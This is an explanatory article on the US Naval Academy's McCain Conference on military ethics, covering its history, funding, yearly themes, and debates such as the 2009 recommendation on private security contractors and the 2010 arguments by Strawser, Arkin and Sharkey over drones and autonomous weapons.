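# The McCain Conference on Military Ethics and Leadership at the US Naval Academy

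## What is the McCain Conference, and how is an edition put together?

The McCain Conference is a yearly meeting on military ethics at the United States Naval Academy in Annapolis, Maryland, the college that trains officers for the US Navy and Marine Corps. The Academy's centre for ethical leadership, the Stockdale Center, organises it. Each edition has one theme and usually runs for two days in spring. Past themes include new weapons, cyber operations, artificial intelligence and the state of liberal democracy. Most speakers are academics or senior officers. They speak to midshipmen (the Academy's students), Academy staff, and visitors from universities, war colleges and the other service academies, such as West Point and the Air Force Academy.

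### The Stockdale Center and its donors

The Center is slightly older than the conference. The Secretary of the Navy established it in 1998 as the Center for the Study of Professional Military Ethics, at the end of a bad decade for the Academy. The Los Angeles Times, in *Think Tank to Develop Military Ethics Training*, reported that the launch followed test-cheating, allegations of sexual harassment by students, and criminal charges against midshipmen. Private donors were to fund the Center, which would hold conferences and collect case studies for ethics training across the armed forces. The U.S. Naval Academy's *Strategic Initiative*, a planning page that still uses the old name, already lists conferences and a resident fellows programme among the Center's activities. The Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership says it took its present name in February 2006 to honour Vice Admiral James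 B. Stockdale, a 1947 graduate and Navy pilot who spent more than seven years as a prisoner of war in North Vietnam.

Cindy McCain endowed the conference in 2001 with a gift in honour of her husband, Senator John McCain, who graduated from the Academy in 1958. The Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership's *McCain Conference* page gives this history and attributes part of the funding to a later gift from Michael Bloomberg, the businessman and former mayor of New York. The Center counted its April 2018 conference as the eighteenth, which fits a yearly conference that began in 2001. Godfrey (2024), in *2024 Annual McCain Conference*, a Navy photo caption, counted the April 2024 conference as the twenty-third, one fewer than a conference every year would give. The missing year is almost certainly 2020, the first year of the pandemic, for which the Center lists no conference video.

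Other donors have joined over time. In 2018, alumni of the Academy's classes of 1965 and 1986 supported the conference alongside Cindy McCain. The Center credited Bloomberg Philanthropies with supporting the 2024 edition. The U.S. Naval Academy Foundation's *2022 Donor Report* (2023) lists Bloomberg Philanthropies among donors with lifetime gifts of between $1 million and $2.5 million, but that range covers all giving to the Foundation, so it is unclear how much of Bloomberg's money goes to the conference.

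The same pattern holds for the Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership as a whole. Its director, Joseph Thomas, said in a 2019 interview for the U.S. Naval Academy Alumni Association and Foundation's *New Era at the Stockdale Center* that very little of the budget came from government appropriations. But the Center's *2023-2024 Impact Report* lists the event planner, the financial analyst and several serving officers as government-funded, while donors pay for the director, the head of research and the fellows. So the conference runs largely on private money, but its organiser is part of the Navy, whose conduct and weapons are often discussed there.

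### From a year's study to a theme

Each year the Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership takes in three or four resident fellows, a mix of civilian academics and military professionals, who spend the year on one question of military ethics. That question then becomes the theme of the conference. According to the Center's *Fellowship Program* page, the fellows also meet in a weekly research seminar, travel to consult other experts, teach midshipmen as guest instructors, write course material and publish in journals and books. The classes of 1958, 1962 and 1973 and a ten-year gift from Donald and Beverly Freeman help fund the fellowships.

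The Center advertises the fellowships widely, and its dean of research and its director of research and scholarship review the applications. Edward Barrett held both titles for at least part of the conference's history. He was a fellow in 2007-08, is listed as the author of the summary of the 2010 edition, appeared in the online sessions of 2021, and is taking part in the research for 2027. No one else appears as regularly in the conference's records, and his interests have probably had some influence on what it discusses.

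The evidence for this cycle is good for some years and thin for others. The Congressional Digest's *Ethical Ramifications of New Military Technologies* (2013) describes a year-long fellows' project on emerging military technologies that ended in the 2010 conference. For 2013, the Alexander Hamilton Institute reported that its fellow Christopher Hill and the other visiting scholars presented the findings of a year's seminar on America's position as a great power. Thomas described the same sequence in 2019, as did the Center for 2024. The 2027 topic, the moral foundations of the American founding, is already public, as are the names of the four fellows studying it. For most other editions, there is only a list of fellows, without topics, going back to 2006-07.

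Three fellows were in residence in 2019-20, but there appears to have been no conference in 2020. The Center did produce a set of online discussions about liberal democracy and the international order, apparently around that time. Participants included the political scientists Francis Fukuyama and Patrick Deneen and the political theorist William Galston. All three spoke at the 2024 edition on liberal democracy, for which Galston was also a fellow. A theme may therefore develop over more than the single year of study in the official description.

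### Two days in Annapolis

The theme of the two-day conference in April 2026 was "The Military Profession in the Era of Great Power Conflict", and the venue was the Jack C. Taylor Conference Center of the US Naval Institute, which also housed the 2024 edition. The agenda in the Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership's *McCain Conference Information* opens the first morning with a welcome from the Academy's superintendent and a keynote by General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's most senior officer. Charles Pede, a retired lieutenant general, gives the next keynote, on the role of military lawyers in large-scale combat. A third keynote, on the second afternoon, covers the move from counterinsurgency to large-scale war.

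Panels take up the rest of the programme. Five of the six have only two speakers, and each of those five joins two subjects in about an hour:

- supreme emergency and conscription
- lawfare (the use of law as a weapon) and nuclear deterrence
- artificial intelligence and "supersoldiers"
- outer space and territorial rights
- proxy wars and ending war

Each panel's subjects seem to be listed in the same order as its speakers. Michael Walzer, for instance, is listed first on the opening panel, and his book *Just and Unjust Wars* took the phrase "supreme emergency" from Winston Churchill to describe a threat so grave and so close that a state might override the rule against attacking civilians. If that reading is right, a panel is closer to a pair of short lectures than to a debate on a shared question. The sixth panel has three speakers, on Chinese, Russian and Iranian warfare ethics. There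 are sixteen speakers in all. The program also includes breakfast and lunch on both days and a reception on the first evening for those who have registered.

The Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership's *Biographies 2025* covers seventeen people invited to the 2025 edition, "Ethics and the Law of War". Three were lawyers in government service: a Navy captain, a Marine major general and a Defense Department counsel who had advised on policies including the use of autonomy in weapons. Nearly all the others were professors of law, philosophy or politics, from Oxford, Stockholm and Edinburgh as well as American universities.

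At least six of the seventeen held or had held a post at the Center or the Academy. Two of them, Adil Haque and Brenner Fissell, were fellows that year. Walzer, the philosopher David Lefkowitz and the war-college professor Yvonne Chiu were all on the programme again in 2026. The group is fairly small, as one would expect when the year's fellows and their colleagues supply much of the expertise. A speaker's appearance at the conference is therefore weak evidence that the wider field has taken up an idea.

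Many of the arguments at the conference draw on the just war tradition, a body of moral thought about when and how war may be fought. The Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership's *Stockdale Center Newsletter Spring 2018* (2018) describes an example from the 2018 edition, which was on conflict within states. The philosopher Kit Wellman applied the tradition's test of proportionality, which weighs the harm a war does against the good it aims at, to the American Civil War. He argued that the bloodshed outweighed the aim of ending slavery if other incentives could have led the South to give slavery up. Audience members disputed both this judgment and the idea that other incentives could have worked. Allen Buchanan of Duke University criticized the method, arguing that philosophers apply just war principles too abstractly and rely on simple analogies that miss the legal, economic and political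 institutions around a real conflict.

Students sometimes speak too. In 2024, three midshipmen from the graduating class joined a Marine officer and a Navy chaplain on a panel about what the troubles of liberal democracy mean for the military.

In 2021 the Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership dropped the two-day format and held the conference online. Its *Stockdale Center News* lists sessions numbered up to Day 7, most with two guests. The early sessions covered the ethics of spying, and their guests included former practitioners such as Michael Morell, former deputy director of the CIA, and David Omand, former head of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. From the fifth day the subject was the "grey zone", meaning hostile acts between states that fall short of open war, such as hostage-taking, media warfare and election manipulation.

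### How many people come

The largest figures come from a fundraising document, the U.S. Naval Academy Alumni Association and Foundation's *Campaign Report* (2022), which credits the conference with 162 speakers and more than 900 attendees "since the last campaign". The report covers a campaign that ran from July 2012 to June 2021, but the previous campaign had ended years earlier, so the count could start well before 2012.

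The report's other figures suggest a shorter period. It counts 27 fellows, and the Center's list has exactly three for each of the nine academic years from 2012-13 to 2020-21. The earliest conference theme the report names is cyber operations, from the 2012 edition. If that edition took place in spring, as those of 2013, 2018, 2024 and 2026 did, it came just before the campaign opened. The most likely span is therefore 2012 to 2021 without 2020, or nine editions, with an average of 18 speakers and about 100 attendees per edition.

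Later figures are compatible with this. The Foundation reported 23 speakers and 140 attendees for 2022. The Center reported 20 experts and an audience of "up to 300" for 2024, which may reflect real growth or just looser counting. A hundred or so people is the size of a specialist workshop, though the fundraisers call the conference "the nation's premier military ethics event". All of these numbers come from the organisers or their fundraising bodies, and none comes with an explanation of who counts as an attendee.

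### What an edition leaves behind

Video is the conference's most regular product. The Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership's *McCain Conference Video* page lists fourteen editions from 2010 to 2024, every year except 2020. The page gives the 2024 edition the title of the 2022 one, on military artificial intelligence, and the Navy's photo caption for 2024 describes a conference on character, which was the 2023 subject. The Center's impact report is more reliable because it lists the speakers and their topics, which make clear that the 2024 theme was liberal democracy. The public-affairs channel C-SPAN carried the second day of that edition.

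Print publication is less regular. In the same report, the Center announced a plan for the Naval Institute Press to publish the 2024 proceedings late that year. The fundraisers credit the Center's research programme with more than 160 publications over the campaign period, but that total covers all the programme's publications, not just those connected to a conference.

After some editions the Center also wrote an executive summary or command brief, a short document of findings and recommendations for the heads of the Navy and Marine Corps. The 2010 brief is the easiest to trace because the *Journal of Military Ethics* published it at the end of a special issue, as *Executive Summary and Command Brief* (Barrett, 2010). That edition of the conference covered soldier enhancement, non-lethal weapons, cyber-warfare and unmanned systems. An unmanned system is a military vehicle or aircraft with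 no person aboard, whether someone steers it remotely or its own software does. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. A drone whose remote pilot decides when to fire is therefore unmanned but not autonomous.

The 2009 edition also produced recommendations. In 2018 the Center's newsletter named the Secretary of the Navy, the Chief of Naval Operations and the Commandant of the Marine Corps as recipients of that year's summary.

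## Which themes has it taken up, and have its recommendations been noticed?

The earliest known theme is from the 2009 edition. By the organisers' numbering, eight editions came before it, from 2001 to 2008. In the table below, the titles for 2010 to 2023 come from the video list of the Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership. Sources give the edition numbers for 2009, 2018 and 2024 to 2026, and the others are inferred by counting.

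| Year | Edition | Theme | Mainly about technology? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2008 | 1st–8th | Not known | Not known |
| 2009 | 9th | Military contractors in combat areas (formal title not known) | No |
| 2010 | 10th | New Warriors and Weapons: The Ethics of Emerging Military Technologies | Yes |
| 2011 | 11th | Ten Years Later: Warfare Ethics Since 9/11 | No |
| 2012 | 12th | Warfare in a New Domain: The Ethics of Military Cyber Operations | Yes |
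| 2013 | 13th | Ethics and Societal Decline | No |
| 2014 | 14th | Comparative Warfare Ethics | No |
| 2015 | 15th | Teaching the Just War Tradition | No |
| 2016 | 16th | The State and Future of Civil-Military Relations | No |
| 2017 | 17th | The Ethics of Future Conflict Scenarios | Unclear from the title |
| 2018 | 18th | The Ethics of Intrastate Conflict | No |
| 2019 | 19th | Moral Virtue and Moral Injury | No |
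| 2020 | None | | |
| 2021 | 20th | The Ethics of Intelligence and Gray Zone Operations | No |
| 2022 | 21st | The Ethics of Military Artificial Intelligence | Yes |
| 2023 | 22nd | Moral Character and Assessment | No |
| 2024 | 23rd | Liberal Democracy: Challenges, Critiques and Solutions | No |
| 2025 | 24th | Ethics and the Law of War | No |
| 2026 | 25th | The Military Profession in the Era of Great Power Conflict | No |

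Only three of the seventeen editions since 2009 were clearly about technology, and the third came ten years after the second. Some editions on other subjects include a single session on technology, such as the 2026 panel on artificial intelligence and "supersoldiers". Most years, the subject is people and institutions, namely who fights, under what rules, and for what kind of state. The 2018 edition covered revolutions, secession, coups, intervention and refugees, according to the Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership.

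The conference titles vary between sources. The 2013 theme appears as "Ethics and Societal Decline", but the Alexander Hamilton Institute called it "The Ethical Dimensions of Extraordinary National Challenges". The content was probably the same. Christopher Hill, the Institute's fellow at the Center that year, proposed that the armed forces find ways to reward savings in the defense budget and have the service academies' ethics departments teach a course on how American government and economic policy work. The Institute also mentioned earlier conferences on drones and on "just war theory in the modern world". The one on drones fits 2010, and the other could be from 2011 or a year whose theme hasn't been found.

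### The missing year and the mislabelled one

The numbering and the video list both suggest that 2020 was the one year without a conference, probably because of the pandemic. The U.S. Naval Academy's *USNA Cancels All Public Commissioning Week 2020 Events* (2020) is dated 10 April, about when the conference would normally meet. In it the superintendent, Vice Admiral Sean Buck, cancelled the public events around that year's graduation because of the coronavirus. The conference, which brings in visitors from other academies and universities, would have faced the same problem. But the announcement does not mention the conference, and no separate notice of its cancellation has been found.

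The conference agenda, which the advocacy group STARRS reproduced in a critical article, shows that the theme of the 2024 edition was liberal democracy. The agenda and the Center's impact report give nearly the same title and list the same keynote speakers. The Center's video page and Godfrey's photo caption both mislabel the theme.

Both wrong labels seem to be left over from earlier years, and the caption writer probably reused the 2023 description. The Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership's *Biographies 2023* (2023) lists speakers including the columnist David Brooks, author of *The Road to Character*, and staff from West Point, the Air Force Academy and the Israeli military whose job is to assess character or leadership. The mistake on the video page matters mostly to people tracing the conference's work on AI, who could easily count two editions on the subject when there was one.

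### The 2009 edition on military contractors

By June 2009 the Defense Department was using 13,232 armed private security contractors (PSCs) in Iraq and 5,165 in Afghanistan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD's Use of PSCs in Iraq and Afghanistan* (2009), a background report for members of Congress. Few of the guards were American. In Iraq 88 percent came from third countries, and in Afghanistan 95 percent were Afghans. The best-known abuse, however, involved Blackwater, an American company under contract to the State Department, whose guards shot 17 Iraqi civilians at Nisour Square in Baghdad in September 2007.

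In October 2009, the progressive news site Common Dreams, relying on the Center's newsletter, reported that Blackwater's owner, Erik Prince, had spoken at the conference that April. Officers, human rights groups and other non-governmental organisations also took part. The Carnegie Council, an institute for ethics in international affairs, recorded interviews there with four participants: Thomas Griffith, Thomas X. Hammes, Rick Olson and James Carafano.

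In *Joel Rosenthal Interviews Thomas Griffith* (2009), Griffith, a retired officer, contrasted an officer's oath with a contract. The oath is open-ended, and years of training and socialisation fill in what it demands. A contractor owes only what is written in the contract, and the company is usually set up to deliver no more than that. A commander in the field cannot simply give a contractor orders, because someone else manages the contract. Congress also has less control over contractors, because a company can withhold information as proprietary, while officers promoted to three or four stars promise to testify when called. Griffith did not want a general ban, though. He thought contractors could guard an ambassador in Haiti against crime more cheaply than soldiers could. He had spent a couple of years looking for a good test of which tasks could be outsourced and had not found one.

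Colonel Hammes was more concerned with loyalty. In *Joel Rosenthal Interviews Colonel Thomas X. Hammes* (2009), he said that an American driver might push through an ambush to reach American troops, but a driver from Bangladesh has no reason to. He also said that a local guard may be reliable until the fighting reaches the valley where his own clan lives. He still expected the use of contractors to continue, because the alternative was to call up more reserves or enlarge the forces, and he doubted that any politician would spend the political capital to do so.

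Olson, a retired Army major general who had commanded a division in Afghanistan, could not imagine a battlefield without contractors. He told McCausland, in *Jeffrey McCausland Interviews Eric "Rick" Olson* (2009), that closing with and destroying an enemy had to remain a job for soldiers, but that defending a base was a grey area. He thought the public noticed contractors' deaths less than soldiers', which might make it a little easier to choose force, though he did not believe this drove such decisions. He predicted more contracted guards and more controversy in Afghanistan, because American forces would have to spread out further there than in Iraq.

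The Center's executive summary went further than any of the three. It called for an end to using contractors as security guards, sentries or "even prison guards" in combat areas, and for limiting armed contractors to suitable support work in places where the rule of law holds. The Center considered this restriction "both ethically and strategically necessary" in irregular warfare, such as insurgencies, where the cooperation of civilians is crucial.

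The Center based its reasoning on character as much as law. It held that deadly force belongs with people whose training, character and accountability have earned the nation's trust. It argued that the military cultivates an ethic of "selfless service" that helps its members withstand the pressures of combat, while most corporate ethical standards and the regulations then available were poorly suited to combat. The Center also raised questions about unarmed work, including collecting and analyzing intelligence and training others for combat.

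It is not clear how many participants agreed with the recommendation. The Congressional Research Service credits the text to Vice Admiral Jeff Fowler, then the Academy's superintendent, and there is no record of a vote. Prince is very unlikely to have supported it. The recommendation is therefore best understood as the organisers' position, although Common Dreams attributed it to the whole conference.

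### What happened to the recommendation

The Congressional Research Service noticed it within months. Its report of 29 September 2009 quoted the central passage in a discussion of whether private guards were undermining American efforts in Iraq and Afghanistan. The passage represented one end of the debate, the view that the United States should bar armed contractors from such operations completely. A more limited proposal would have let them guard fixed sites in combat areas and left convoys and bodyguard work to the military. Other analysts thought better oversight might bring contractors up to the standard of soldiers.

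The Pentagon was already working on oversight. In July 2009, three months after the conference, it issued an instruction on managing private security contractors and published an interim rule on how to select, train, equip and supervise them. It also had offices to coordinate contractors' movements and track serious incidents. These measures are based on the assumption that armed contractors will go on working in war zones, which runs against the conference's main recommendation. Despite the suggestive timing, the Congressional Research Service does not link the measures to the conference.

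The number of contractors then rose steeply, as Olson had forecast. Schwartz (2011), in *The Department of Defense's Use of Private Security Contractors in Afghanistan and Iraq*, a later version of the same report, observed that the department appeared to be relying this heavily on armed contractors in combat or stability operations for the first time. Eurasia Review's *Private Security Companies Working For The U.S. Government*, a reprint of Congressional Research Service text, puts the total in Afghanistan at 18,919 in December 2010, the highest the department had recorded in any conflict. The comparable figure for June 2009 was 5,198. Better counting may explain some of the increase, since the department had admitted to problems with its earlier data, but it is unlikely to explain all of a more than threefold rise.

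So the recommendation was cited but not followed. One reason is the shortage of troops that Hammes described, and another is a disagreement about strategy. The Center believed that the military would lose the cooperation of civilians if it used armed contractors. The Defense Department considered hiring local people part of its counterinsurgency strategy, and General Raymond Odierno had argued that jobs for Iraqis would reduce the poverty behind the insurgency. Some evidence supported the Center. In June 2009 a group that worked as a security contractor for the department killed the police chief of Kandahar province. But the Center's case also depended on contractors behaving worse than soldiers, and the Congressional Research Service pointed out that the Center had not tested whether abuses were more common among contractors.

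Common Dreams called the conference "little-publicized" and put Cindy McCain's original gift at $210,000. It contrasted the recommendation with the record of her husband, Senator McCain, who had not co-sponsored a 2007 bill to end the use of private armed guards in war zones. Barack Obama, then also a senator, had not co-sponsored it either. When asked in 2008 whether troops should replace the private guards who protected American diplomats in Iraq, McCain replied, "I'd like it, but we don't have enough." His objection was practical and similar to the one Hammes raised at the conference.

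Hammes did not expect quick results. He thought that contractors were far down the new administration's list of problems and that little would change without a disaster. He put more hope in officers who had dealt with contractors in the field and would one day run the staff colleges, where they could make sure the next generation studied the issue. If the 2009 edition had that kind of influence, citations and troop figures would not show it.

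### The 2024 edition and its critics

The 2024 conference shifted its focus from warfare to the state of liberal democracy. The Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership worried that liberal democracies were faltering and that authoritarian government might now appeal to developing states. Its questions covered the national debt, the loss of well-paid manufacturing jobs, populist anger, identity politics, social media and AI, religion, and whether liberal democracy erodes the civic virtues it needs. Only the last panel dealt directly with the implications for the military, although the debt question also touched on defense.

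STARRS, which campaigns against what it sees as radical racial politics in the armed forces, objected strongly after noticing a photograph of Janel George, a Georgetown law professor who has written on critical race theory. Critical race theory is a body of legal scholarship on how law and institutions sustain racial inequality. STARRS regards it as a form of Marxism and argued that a military academy should teach it only as a threat. It added that hosting such a speaker dishonoured Admiral Stockdale, whom his communist captors in Vietnam had tortured. The group also criticized the invitation to Kimberlé Crenshaw, who coined the theory's name and whom George seems to have replaced. Its other objections were that the United States is a constitutional republic, not a democracy, and that many of the speakers had written left-leaning books that treat Donald Trump's populist movement as a danger.

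The agenda that STARRS printed is the best evidence against much of this criticism. George shared her panel with Yascha Mounk, whose book *The Identity Trap* criticizes identity politics. The panel on virtue consisted of Peter Berkowitz of the Hoover Institution and Yuval Levin of the American Enterprise Institute, both conservative scholars at right-leaning think tanks. Patrick Deneen, who wrote *Why Liberalism Failed*, had his own keynote, as did Francis Fukuyama, who defends liberalism. The complaint about the word "democracy" is mostly about terminology, since political scientists use "liberal democracy" for any elected government limited by constitutional rights, including the American one.

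The group had a better point about populism. The two speakers on that panel were William Galston, whose book on the subject is subtitled *The Populist Threat to Liberal Democracy*, and Sheri Berman, a political scientist who studies the history of European democracy. Neither champions populism. Deneen came closest to doing so, but he spoke in a separate session, so the audience did not hear the two sides debate on one panel.

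## What came out of the 2010 conference on new military technologies?

The 2010 conference took place on 22 and 23 April and concluded a year of research by five institutions: the Naval Academy, Arizona State University, Case Western Reserve University, California Polytechnic State University and the Naval Postgraduate School. According to ASU News' *Garreau to attend McCain Conference at Naval Academy* (2010), people from universities, government and industry were to discuss the ethics and law of robotics, nanotechnology, biomedical enhancement and information systems.

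No full programme has been found, and the only speaker confirmed in the public record is Joel Garreau, a professor at Arizona State's law school who had written a book on technologies that alter minds and bodies. His panel was to weigh the arguments for and against enhancing soldiers with drugs, machines and genetic techniques, and to recommend education, policy and laws.

### The brief to the Navy and the Marine Corps

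Only the abstract of the 2010 command brief, which closes the special issue of the *Journal of Military Ethics*, is freely available. In it, Barrett gives the conference title as "New Warriors/New Weapons", slightly different from the one on the Center's video list, and says the brief is addressed to the Chief of Naval Operations and the Commandant of the Marine Corps. The abstract includes none of the recommendations, so the public record does not show whether the Center advised the service chiefs to pursue autonomous weapons, restrict them or wait.

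Barrett was one of eleven people who wrote a 2011 law-review article on the international governance of autonomous military robots. Its other authors included Ronald Arkin, Patrick Lin and George Lucas, who all wrote for the special issue. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), quotes a sentence from the article about designing robots without emotions that cloud their judgment. Nearly the same sentence appears in Arkin's own article for the special issue. Arkin's ideas were evidently current in this group, but that is poor evidence of what the Center told two service chiefs.

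### The special issue

George Lucas, a former holder of the Academy's ethics chair, introduced the issue with *Postmodern War* (2010). He started from predictions about the future of war that the Italian writer Umberto Eco had made during the 1991 Gulf War. Lucas thought the new technologies might make war the easiest way to settle a political conflict, when it should be the last resort, but might also make it less indiscriminate and turn some of it into something like police work by international peacekeeping forces.

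Seven articles come between the introduction and the brief. Peter Singer, Lin, Arkin, Bradley Strawser and Sharkey wrote mostly about robots, and Randall Dipert and James Cook about cyber-warfare. Nothing confirms that any of the articles began as a talk at the conference in Annapolis. Dipert's paper is listed in the programme for the 2010 meeting of the International Society for Military Ethics (ISME). Arkin cites news reports from as late as July 2010, and Singer consulted websites in October, so both were still working on their texts well after the April conference, though they may have spoken there.

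Lin's article comes closest to the subject of Garreau's panel. In the advance version, the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Military 2.0*, he distinguishes enhancement from therapy. Steroids count as therapy for a patient with muscular dystrophy, because they restore strength the patient would otherwise have had, but as enhancement for a healthy athlete. The military projects he lists include a mechanical suit for lifting heavy loads, research on resistance to stress, and a programme to let people digest grass. Because soldiers eventually go home, Lin asks whether enhancements must be temporary or reversible, and what would happen if large numbers of enhanced veterans entered the civilian job market.

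Most of the discussion, however, was about armed, remotely piloted aircraft such as the Predator and the Reaper, according to *Automated warfare*, a later review of the special issue and the books that followed it.

### Strawser on needless risk

Strawser's article, "Moral Predators", defends these remotely piloted aircraft. He regards them as one more step in a long history of moving soldiers further from their enemies for their own protection. Olsthoorn (2022), in *Killing from a Safe Distance*, quotes the central passages, and the argument can be set out in four steps:

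1. Anyone who orders another person to pursue a good goal should, other things being equal, avoid exposing that person to a potentially lethal risk, unless the risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. The chosen means must also be just and must not make the world worse. Strawser calls this the principle of unnecessary risk.
2. Some military attacks are justified.
3. Remotely piloted aircraft protect the pilot without reducing the ability to act justly.
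4. Commanders who order a justified attack therefore have a duty to use them where they can.

1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) uses the example of a bomb-disposal robot, which makes the reasoning easier to see. Suppose a patrol finds a bomb beside a road. The officer in charge can send a technician in a padded suit or a small robot that someone steers from behind a wall, and both would disarm the bomb equally well. Sending the technician would be wrong because it would risk a life for no gain. But if the robot's gripper is so clumsy that the bomb would probably go off next to a row of houses, the officer may order the technician to go, because doing so could protect the houses.

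In a parallel case, a gunman firing on a village takes the place of the bomb, a pilot replaces the technician, and a Reaper replaces the robot. The officer should send the Reaper, provided its remote crew can tell the gunman from the villagers at least as well as a pilot overhead could.

The comparison with bomb-disposal robots also shows where the argument is weakest. A bomb-disposal robot kills nobody, and owning one does not make an army seek out bombs, but armed drones may well change how often a government decides to attack. Olsthoorn accepts that a drone might kill fewer civilians than a manned aircraft in the same circumstances, but points out that governments also use drones where they would never send a manned aircraft, as in targeted killings in Pakistan and Yemen. In those cases the alternative is no strike at all, which would kill fewer civilians than a drone strike.

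The philosopher Jeff McMahan explains the temptation in *Foreword to Killing by Remote Control* (2012), written for a later book that Strawser edited. Leaders of democracies sometimes want to fight for aims that their citizens do not think worth dying for. The citizens' reluctance constrains those leaders, and remote weapons remove that constraint. Lin had the same worry about robots in general.

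Strawser's principle allows this objection, since it excludes means that make the world worse. But once the objection counts, establishing a duty requires comparing the two aircraft and also judging the policy behind their use.

A different objection comes from the work of Michael Walzer, who holds that soldiers must accept some risk to spare civilians, and that their willingness to do so shows they are serious about protecting them. NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo is the usual example. About 500 civilians died and no one on NATO's side did, and the military ethicist Martin Cook noted that the bombing would have been more precise from a lower and more dangerous altitude.

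A drone changes that calculation because it can fly low and slowly with nobody aboard. If it does see better than a manned aircraft, insisting on a pilot would put both the pilot and the civilians in more danger to prove courage. Olsthoorn makes this reply, and it seems right, but it applies only when an attack would have happened anyway.

### Arkin on machines and the laws of war

Arkin, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech who was doing research for the US Army, went further than Strawser and defended autonomous weapons. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he argued that such machines could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly, and that this would save civilian lives.

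His starting point is that soldiers often fall short. He relies heavily on a 2006 report by the office of the Army's Surgeon General on the mental health and ethics of American troops in Iraq:

- About 10 percent of soldiers and marines reported mistreating noncombatants.
- 17 percent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents.
- 45 percent of soldiers and 60 percent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person.
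- Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels.

Arkin then argues that a machine need not share the causes of this behaviour. It has no life to protect, so it can hold fire until a target is certain, and a commander can sacrifice it. Its designers can leave out fear and anger. It also need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to read new information as confirmation of what they already believe. Arkin cites this tendency as part of the reason the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

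He also expected better sensors and faster combination of information from many sources. He thought that a robot in a mixed unit could record and report violations, and that its presence alone might make soldiers behave better.

The survey is weaker evidence than it first appears. Most of the items measure attitudes. The 10 percent figure covers people who hit or kicked a civilian or damaged property unnecessarily, so it doesn't show how often soldiers kill unlawfully. More importantly, machines would not necessarily do better just because people do badly.

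Another of Arkin's examples points the opposite way. He cites a Second World War study in which only 15 percent of 400 men had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80 percent had the chance. Historians have since questioned those figures. Arkin uses them to show how hard it is to make people fight, but soldiers' reluctance to shoot also protects civilians near the front, and a robot would not have it unless someone built it in.

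Arkin acknowledged that nobody had yet turned the laws of war into rules that a machine could apply in real time, built software that could reliably tell fighters from civilians, or settled who would be responsible for what the machine did. He called his results very preliminary and said it was too early to tell whether the project would succeed.

In the same issue, Singer's *The Ethics Of Killer Apps* dismissed Arkin's "ethical governor", the software meant to keep a weapon within the law, as only a design concept. Singer also doubted that working software would solve the problem, because enemies adapt. In Somalia, an American soldier came under fire from a man whose rifle stuck out between two kneeling women while four children sat on his back. Singer argued that the law is often unclear in such cases, so programmers have no settled legal answer to encode.

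Against an enemy using human shields, Arkin's robot would have one advantage, because it could hold its fire even if that meant being hit. But an enemy who noticed this would have a strong reason to use more human shields.

### Sharkey on autonomous targeting

Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Sheffield, took the opposite view in *Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting* (2010). Since 2004, most US military plans for robots had described removing human control in stages. At first a person approves each attack ("in the loop"), then only supervises ("on the loop"), and finally the machine acts alone. Sharkey thought this risked breaking two rules of humanitarian law: distinction, which requires attackers to separate fighters from civilians, and proportionality. He also saw intelligence agencies' existing use of drones for legally doubtful killings as a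 warning, and he wanted world leaders to address the issue before the technology spread further.

His 2012 article sets out the case in more detail. On distinction, he argued that robots lacked sensors good enough to tell a civilian from a fighter, a definition of "civilian" that a programmer could put into code, and the common sense to read a situation. The law does not provide a usable definition, because the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. He gave the Israeli Harpy as an example of a machine's limits. It circles until it detects a radar signal, checks the signal against a database and dives at any radar that is not friendly. It cannot tell whether the radar belongs to an anti-aircraft battery or stands on the roof of a school.

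Sharkey distinguished an easy proportionality problem from a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the munition that does the least damage around a target, and the US military already had software for that. If 200 children are in a school near the target, with the right bomb 50 might die instead of all 200. The hard problem is deciding whether the target is worth attacking at all if 50 children will die. Sharkey insisted that a human commander who can be held accountable should make that decision.

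Sharkey's last main point was about accountability. If an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, responsibility might lie with the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer or the officials who approved it, and each can blame the others. Singer made the related point that decisions people made years earlier and thousands of miles away may shape what the machine does. Sharkey concluded that states should ban autonomous targeting.

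He also objected to Arkin's language, arguing that calling a robot "ethical" or "humane" suggests abilities it does not have. If the law forces a care home to install a thermostat that keeps its residents warm, nobody calls the thermostat ethical, because the people who required it made the moral decision. This correction is fair, but it does not refute Arkin's main claim, since a thermostat can still keep people warmer than a negligent owner would.

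Sharkey's technical claims describe the machines of 2010 to 2012. He expected machines to be capable of limited visual discrimination, in narrow conditions, within fifty years. Machine vision has improved much faster, which weakens his point about sensors. His arguments about the hard proportionality problem and blame do not depend on sensors, and they have held up better.

Others have challenged the argument from blame. The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, whom Sharkey quotes and disagrees with, warned that insisting on individual criminal liability could block systems that would reduce harm to civilians. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, argued that what matters most is whether a weapon redistributes risk fairly, and that some killer robots would. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and respect*, took a position closer to Sharkey's,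 but for a different reason. He thought the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings was stronger than critics had admitted, but that such weapons still fail to respect the enemy's humanity.

A narrower rule would avoid much of this dispute. In *Brave New Warfare*, a master's thesis that Lucas co-advised, Navy lieutenant Larkin (2011) concluded that lethal autonomy works best against enemy weapons and aircraft in highly predictable settings, and should not target people. Some weapons in use in 2010 already fit this description, including one on Lin's list of military robots, the Phalanx, a shipboard gun with an automatic mode that identifies, tracks and shoots down incoming missiles. But Lin also reported sentry robots on the borders of Israel and South Korea that could shoot trespassers.

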